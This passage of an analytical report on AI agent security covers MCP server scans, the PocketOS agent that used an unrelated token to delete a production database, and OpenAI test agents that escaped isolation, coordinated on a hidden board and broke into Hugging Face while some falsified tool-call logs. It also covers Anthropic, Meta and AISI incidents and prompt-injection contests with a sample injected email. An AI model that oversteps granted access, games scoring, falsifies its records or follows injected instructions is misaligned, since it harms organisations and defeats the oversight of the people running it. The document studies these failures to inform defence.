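They then tried to reproduce 150 findings in an isolated environment and succeeded with 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 chains they tried. When they ran only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, the harmful effect never appeared, which is good evidence that the combination of tools caused it. One confirmed finding, involving a widely used browser-automation server, was initially ruled out of scope, but a later patch fixed the same behaviour.

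The scanner checks each server separately, but an agent may be connected to several at once. One company's mail server, another's file server and a third's web-browsing server can together complete the lethal trifecta, even if each passed review. Only the person or organization that connects them can see the combination.

### Reading one scanner's figures

A buyer who sees only one of these studies could come away with almost any impression of MCP.

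| Study | What it examined | Headline figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registered servers | 11.1% with a high-severity finding | About a third of these are probably false alarms |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% without OAuth | Many may require another credential |
| Hasan and colleagues | Code of 1,899 open-source servers | 5.5% with tool poisoning | How many descriptions were really malicious |
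| Zha and colleagues | Code of 10,121 servers | 27,123 findings | How many servers have a real flaw |

The figures count different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. A buyer should find out whether a percentage refers to servers or to findings, and whether anybody checked a sample by hand. If nobody has measured the scanner's precision, a high percentage may mean only that the scanner is easily triggered.

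Even a well-measured rate is little help in judging the particular server a company wants to install. If a scanner like Kraishan's flags that server for command injection, the alarm is probably false, but someone should read the code before connecting the server to anything valuable. A clean result is also weak evidence of safety, because the scan may not cover disguised instructions, combinations with other tools or later versions. Results from live servers also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared by 24 July.

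The buyer has more control over what the server can reach. The buyer can run a local server under a separate account with access to one folder, and can give a remote server a read-only token. These limits help whether the danger comes from a bug, a poisoned description or a later rug pull. The May 2026 guidance from six government cyber agencies also covers third-party components.

### What changed in 2026

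The protocol's maintainers published a major revision on 28 July 2026. Authorisation is still optional, but the rules for implementing it are stricter. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several measures to keep clients from confusing one authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, with another. A client connected to many MCP servers may deal with many authorisation servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a login code issued by a legitimate one. According to the project's notes on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this kind of attack is more prevalent when one client uses many servers.

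Clients must now check the issuer's name when a login response includes it, and must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another. The issuer check is incomplete because authorisation servers are only encouraged to include the name. If a server omits it and has not advertised support for it, the client continues the login without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a future version.

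The specification also forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for a different service or passing them on. Forwarding a caller's token can create a confused deputy. Kraishan estimates that about 0.5% of the scanned servers contain code that forwards tokens this way.

The specification recommends least privilege for scopes. A client should start with the permissions it needs and ask for more when a server refuses a call. But each new request should also include all the permissions the client already had, so that it doesn't lose access. An agent's authority can therefore keep growing during a long task unless someone revokes permissions.

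The revision also lets clients subscribe to notices that a server's list of tools has changed. This helps with legitimate updates, but a hostile server can change its tools without sending a notice.

The registry, which was still a preview in July, has stricter rules about its own records. Every publication needs a unique version label and, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, publishers cannot change a version's metadata after publication. A February update, visible in a copy of the registry's code on GitCode, lets publishers mark a version as deprecated or deleted and direct users to an alternative. The maintainers remove malware and spam, but *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

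The registry's records are permanent, but the software they refer to can change. For a remote server, the record contains an address, and the publisher can change the code behind that address without publishing a new version. In August, after the July revision, Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. A publisher could therefore rewrite a tool's description, the text that enters the model's context, without leaving a trace in the registry.

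Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host. In the meantime, a client can store the server's host and a digital fingerprint of its package at first use, and warn the user if either changes. The fingerprint would reveal a modified local package. For a remote server, the client would detect a new host but not new code at the old one. The client could also compare tool descriptions each time it connects, but this would miss code changes that leave the descriptions the same.

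## PocketOS: a coding agent that deleted a company's production database

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses, deleted the company's live database. No attacker had poisoned a tool description or hidden an instruction. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Most of the public details come from that post, though the hosting company, Railway, has confirmed the central facts.

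### Nine seconds

PocketOS used Cursor, a programming tool whose agent can edit code and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, by Crane's account, decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway.

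The agent needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent the token with a single request to Railway's API, which lets other programs give Railway commands. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately.

The volume held the live production database, which contained customers' reservations and payments. It also held its own backups, so the deletion erased those too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and that the newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

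The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April. Some reports give 25 April, but Crane says it happened on a Friday afternoon, and 24 April was a Friday.

### The outage and the recovery

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

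Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time PocketOS had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then the company was running again on the old backup, with three months of records missing.

Railway recovered the data after about two days, according to Computing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane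 feared when he wrote his post, but PocketOS didn't know that weekend that any recent copy had survived.

### What failed

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane says the project's settings contained explicit safety rules, and that Cursor advertises guardrails in its documentation against commands that could destroy a production environment. He also cites a bug in a mode that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. A Cursor employee acknowledged the bug in December 2025, but Crane does not say the agent was in that mode this time. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

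Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access can be limited. Crane writes that nobody can restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect gives administrator access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to a single environment. The token in this case covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave too much access.

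Crane was wrong about limiting tokens by environment, but his complaint about limiting them by operation still looks sound. The token was for managing domains, presumably those of the live service. Even if Crane had limited it to the production environment, it might still have been able to delete the production volume. Least privilege called for a token that could only change domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any of the three kinds he lists that way. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but these are for third-party applications acting on a user's behalf.

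Railway also protected against mistaken deletions only on its website, where users had 48 hours to change their mind after deleting a volume. A deletion through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out their requests. An engineer normally writes such a script in advance and knows what each step is for, whereas the PocketOS agent composed its request on the spot from its own interpretation of the task.

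A backup on the same volume as the original data can help when a faulty program overwrites some records, but it doesn't protect against losing the volume. Crane goes slightly too far in arguing that such a backup protects against none of the failures that matter.

Computing reports that many people on X blamed PocketOS as well. Crane accepted part of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes his reply to one critic: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." PocketOS also had no recent backup of its own outside Railway.

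### Which change would have saved the data

If the token had only allowed changes to domains, Railway would have refused the agent's deletion request. Keeping the token off the computer would also have prevented the deletion, provided the agent could not find another powerful token. The agent had already searched for a credential once, so a company that relies on this approach has to remove every powerful token that the agent could find.

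A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not complete it. Many websites ask the user to type the name of the thing they are deleting, but an agent can type a name as easily as it can send the first request. Crane therefore asks for approval through a separate channel, such as a text message. That would have stopped the deletion if the person who received the message had noticed that the volume belonged to production. An approval request that showed only the volume's long identification code might not have made this clear. (The limits of human approval come up again with CaMeL.)

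With a 48-hour delay, the agent could still have made its mistake, but PocketOS could have reversed it. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so he would have had plenty of time. At worst, the database would have been offline until somebody cancelled the deletion. Railway has since added this delay to its API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

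Recent backups stored elsewhere would have reduced the loss, but PocketOS would still have had to restore the database and would have lost any data customers had entered since the last backup.

The narrow token is the best single safeguard against what happened on 24 April, but the delay protects against more kinds of mistakes. It works even if the company has misjudged a token's scope, and it guards against careless employees as well as agents. The delay doesn't help with actions that take effect outside the system, such as sending an email.

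Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects they cover and offers a fixed set of tools. His conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by sending a request from the command line, and any agent that can run commands can do the same if it finds a suitable token.

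### The agent's "confession"

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this reply as the agent's testimony, "on the record, in writing", and most press coverage quoted it at length.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier action, the model writes new text based on its context, which here probably included its rules, a record of its tool calls and a question from an upset customer. The model can't consult a stored account of its reasons, and it can produce a fluent, contrite explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the tool call. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* sensibly advises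 caution about the details that came from the chatbot.

Parts of the confession can be compared with other evidence. The agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent had not broken the rule as written, though it had plainly ignored the rule's purpose. The activity log should show whether the agent had read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume, but no log can confirm that it believed the volume belonged to staging.

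What the agent believed when it deleted the volume matters for choosing a remedy. Clearer labels might have stopped it if it mistook a production volume for a staging one, but might not have if it never considered the difference. PC Gamer takes the confession to mean that the AI knowingly broke its guidelines, but a statement written after the event can't establish what the model was representing before it. The text the agent produced just before the call would be better evidence, though still not conclusive. Crane's post reproduces the command and the confession but not that text.

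### Replit and the leaked passwords

An agent made by Replit, an online programming company, had deleted a database nine months earlier. According to the newsletter *It took 9 seconds three months of data gone*, in July 2025 it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The freeze was an instruction to the model. A read-only database credential would have blocked the deletion.

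The Replit agent also offered an explanation, saying it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, but this deserves the same caution as the PocketOS confession. The newsletter describes a third case, from March 2026, in which a Claude Code agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database while trying to clean up duplicates it had created by mistake. As at PocketOS, the agent chose a destructive way to fix a problem.

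An agent can also expose secrets without deleting anything. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant on a routine code review could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords. The assistant wrote that it had exposed production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. TechRadar files the story under NordLayer, a security company, and one of its products, so the account may come from a vendor.

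Like the agent at PocketOS, this agent improvised when it lacked something it needed. It looked more widely than the task required and found live credentials. But a 48-hour undo would not have helped, because nobody can make a leaked password secret again. The company has to replace it and check whether anyone used it in the meantime. An agent can expose a secret just by reading it, because software often sends the agent's context to the model provider's servers and saves it in a log.

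A better-documented leak came from a Claude Code feature meant to spare users repeated approval requests. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Claude Code saved secrets in a local settings file when it recorded what the user had approved, and some developers then published that file with their code. The security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in places such as older versions of the code and saved agent conversations.

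### Cyera's 188 cases

The data-security company Cyera has tried to collect such incidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (Cyera, 2026) presents the company's new product, Agent Guardian, as a way to address the problem.

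The researchers gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on sources including incident databases, the security press and online discussions of software failures. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases, including the 188. Halamish and Tokarev do not say how often the reviewers overruled the model, or give rules precise enough for someone else to repeat the selection.

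The report's numbers are also hard to reconcile. It describes the 188 incidents in one place as cases of direct harm without an attacker, and in another as cases that involved corporate production environments. The three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but the report doesn't say so. It also lists three incidents with the same $47,000 bill for a runaway agent, so it may have counted one story more than once.

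Some examples in the collection fit the definition only loosely, such as robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. Another is the leak of customer records from a Sears chatbot through a publicly accessible database, which sounds like an ordinary configuration error. Other examples are based on a single user's complaint on GitHub. The PocketOS entry, which came a month after Railway announced that it had recovered all the data, says that the company permanently lost some of it.

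Even a perfect version of this list would not give a failure rate, because it includes only cases where something went wrong. Calculating a rate also requires the number of agents or tasks that could have failed. If the 188 cases came from 10,000 deployments, the rate would be nearly 2%; if they came from 10 million, it would be about 0.002%. Nobody knows which is closer, and many failures never become public. Halamish and Tokarev think leaked secrets and access-control failures are heavily under-reported. Their count of 65 deletions and 22 exposures therefore doesn't show that deletion is more common, since a missing database is much harder to hide.

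The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. The researchers found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more incidents even if each agent had become safer, and publicity about a few dramatic cases could encourage more people to report their own.

The collection is more useful as a list of failures to plan for. In one case, an Amazon coding agent's attempt to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment caused an outage of about 13 hours. In another, an agent stuck in a loop made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend. A spending limit would have stopped the loop, but a narrow token might not have, because each call could have been within the token's scope.

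## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the legal action that followed

The agents in those cases mostly damaged the organisations that were using them. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

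### The test and the break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage.

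Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It later said that they had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

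Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and so blocked the work. It then used an openly available model on its own machines, and it advises other companies to have one ready.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

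### Why the agents did it

In July, OpenAI said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flag by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained it, so they searched Hugging Face for clues.

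OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Many agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the post as authorisation. This exchange resembles indirect prompt injection, although no outsider wrote the instruction. METR counted 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in.

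METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, and METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In at least 96 of those transcripts, an agent had falsified the record to show one tool call while it ran another. The cases METR found were small trials, but METR can't rule out having missed others that were better hidden. An organisation that plans to rely on logs after an incident should therefore keep them where the agent cannot alter them.

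### The access OpenAI thought it had given

OpenAI intended to let the agents install software packages and do nothing else outside their isolated machines. In practice they could reach the internet, one another and Hugging Face, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The service that supplied the packages needed an internet connection, so the agents' isolation depended on the security of that service, which had flaws OpenAI did not know about.

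Crane was similarly wrong about what his token at PocketOS allowed. The token had the extra permissions from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through defences to get their extra access. Both operators knew what they had meant to allow but were wrong about what their agents could do. To know what an agent can access, a deployer has to know what the software behind each tool can reach, as well as which tools the agent has been given.

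OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who handled it did not understand that agents had been communicating and reaching the internet. They repaired the package service, and testing resumed.

OpenAI has a monitoring system that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring since July with the benefit of hindsight.

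### Similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs, which made up three incidents. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

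The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and continued, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, reasoned that it wasn't, and published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal test model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but concedes that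 three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed them to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second account fits the evidence better, because the false statement in the prompt explains why Claude attacked real systems at first, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that a system was real.

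In early August, Meta disclosed a similar case. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company after a testing partner mistakenly gave the model internet access. Fortune (2026) identifies the partner as Irregular. Both developers therefore depended on another company's settings, much as a business that connects an agent to a remote MCP server depends on the server's publisher.

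### The UK study: 10 runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident of its own on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an experiment that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

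In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance prevented it.

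The overall rate of 8% depends on the mix of models. The actions occurred in one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%), nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. The GPT-5.6 Sol run accounted for two of the actions and the Mythos 5 runs for the other 17. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so none of these percentages is a good estimate of how often a fresh run would include such an action.

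Mistakes in the set-up contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

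Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI knew that its agents were online, but it wrongly expected them to use the connection only for the intended purpose. An office that gives an assistant web access to look up suppliers makes the same assumption, unless it also limits which sites the assistant can contact and what it can send them.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

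The complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators the details. Without those details, it is hard to tell how many of these incidents resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were minor.

OpenAI can reply that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. But an operator can foresee that agents will get out without knowing which flaw they will use, and these agents had got out before. OpenAI also says that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response, an admission that probably helps California more than any evidence about the models' general abilities.

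The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. In July, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's August timeline, an internal alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

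*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that it has published a detailed report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support that complaint, but whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests sooner is a separate question. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

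Other states are also pressing OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 states. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which is misleading because OpenAI used the model only internally.

### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly by the end of the month.

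The Next Web also reports that some lawyers argue the EU's AI Act does not cover these tests because it exempts research. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The lawyers' argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal model, which the company never meant to sell. The Commission could reply that a test stops being laboratory research once it reaches another company's live systems. The companies might answer that "testing in real-world conditions" covers only trials planned that way. If they are right, the exemption would protect a developer whose containment failed but not one that ran a public trial on purpose, which would be an odd result for a safety law.

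### From a cyber test to an office

An office assistant is unlikely to behave like this. The agents in the tests were told to attack something and ran without the filters that would normally stop them. The agents most involved at OpenAI also did an unusually large amount of reasoning on their tasks. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies are describing their own products, but AISI, which sells no AI products, also reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

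However, many of these safeguards are designed to detect hacking. Anthropic's filters, for instance, block activity such as writing malware. Such a filter would probably not have stopped the PocketOS agent's deletion request, which looked routine.

The agents' persistence is more likely to carry over to office work. At PocketOS, as at OpenAI, an agent that could not complete its task kept looking until it found access that nobody had meant to give it. In office work, an agent often can't complete a task because a file is missing or a password has expired. An office agent also starts with real credentials and often an internet connection, so it can do damage without discovering any new flaw.

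After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised organisations deploying agents that the risk was no longer hypothetical, though two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and AISI made their own disclosures within days of Anthropic's. But all four concern cyber tests, so they provide little evidence of how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work.

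Anthropic now requires outside testers of its less-protected models to follow stricter rules. These don't apply to customers using its safeguarded models, but some would take an office very little effort to adopt. One is to confirm that a task is possible before giving it to an agent. Another is to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access", which may be false. Testers must also check the boundary around the agent before each test. An office can do a simple version of this by signing in with the agent's credentials and checking what they give access to.

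## A public contest to hijack agents, and what such tests can tell a buyer

The July break-ins happened during tests of what agents can attack. Other tests measure how easily an attacker can take over an agent, and developers now publish the results. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. A buyer comparing two office assistants may see rates of 0.5% and 8.5%, and needs to know what those rates mean for the buyer's own office.

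### The 2025 contest

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the contest on its website and offered $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the results.

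The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a set of rules and a harmful goal for the attacker. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies, and contestants did not know which model they were attacking. In one scenario, the attacker tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. In another, a shopping agent had information showing that its user was 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun.

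An attempt succeeded if the agent leaked confidential information, adopted a forbidden objective, produced prohibited content or took a forbidden action. An automated judge gave a quick ruling, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. Gray Swan reports success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models. Zou and colleagues report higher averages of 12.7% overall, 27.1% for indirect prompt injection, and 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent as its user. These averages must use a smaller denominator than the 1.8 million attempts. The difference between direct and indirect attacks matters more to a buyer than either number, because outsiders can usually reach an office assistant only through the text it reads.

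Every model also failed repeatedly in every scenario, which Zou and colleagues call a 100% success rate. If contestants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have made about 1,900 against each model in each scenario. The 100% therefore means that someone always got through eventually, not that attacks usually worked. A journalist could accurately report the contest's result as 3.4%, 12.7%, 27.1% or 100%.

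Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some not in the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models. Attacks that beat a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou says 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

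Some attacks also worked in many scenarios after small changes. One template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash with only the harmful request changed. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one system and reuse it on another, without access to the target company.

### The contests and system cards of 2026

The models in that contest are now old, and Gray Swan has since held others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that used only indirect injection. In that contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

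In most scenarios, an attacker won only by making the agent do something harmful and keeping any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its inbox summary.

This second condition makes the headline rates understate the risk to a buyer. If an agent sends the salary spreadsheet to a stranger, the stranger still has it even if the agent then tells the employee. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 hid the harmful action in about 24% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

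Attacks that beat robust models were again the most likely to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these attacks worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Choosing a robust model therefore protects a buyer from attackers who practise only on weak models.

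Newer figures come mostly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used in these tests.

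Gray Swan ran a tougher test by replaying 1,810 human-written attacks from its 2026 contests. Attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI may have already seen some of the attacks, because Gray Swan gives developers the data on attacks against their own models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, says that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic announced a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, so some buyers will already be using an agent that these figures don't cover.

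### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Contests are expensive, so researchers often use a benchmark, a set of tasks they can rerun on any model. The best known for agents is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which uses simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tools. It pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's appointments, with an attacker's goal, such as emailing out a security code. Its software puts the attacker's instructions somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email, and runs the agent.

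Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. They also measured how many tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it, since an agent that refused every task would resist every attack without being useful.

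The office suite combines each of its 40 ordinary tasks with each of 6 attacker goals, making 240 pairs. The original version had 629 pairs across all four suites. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number above 900.

In 2024, the attacks supplied with AgentDojo succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents, and adding a filter cut this to 8%. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against relying on such results because it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack. They wanted other researchers to keep adding attacks designed to beat each new defence.

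A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative over time. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly. The models may have become secure, or they may only have learned to resist the attacks in those tests, and a buyer can't tell which from the scores alone.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference it makes when an attacker adapts, by trying a text, seeing how the system responds, rewriting the text and trying again. They attacked 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and some to stop users from getting forbidden answers, and for each they used a method they expected to work. They automated the process in several ways, including a search in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attempts, and also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

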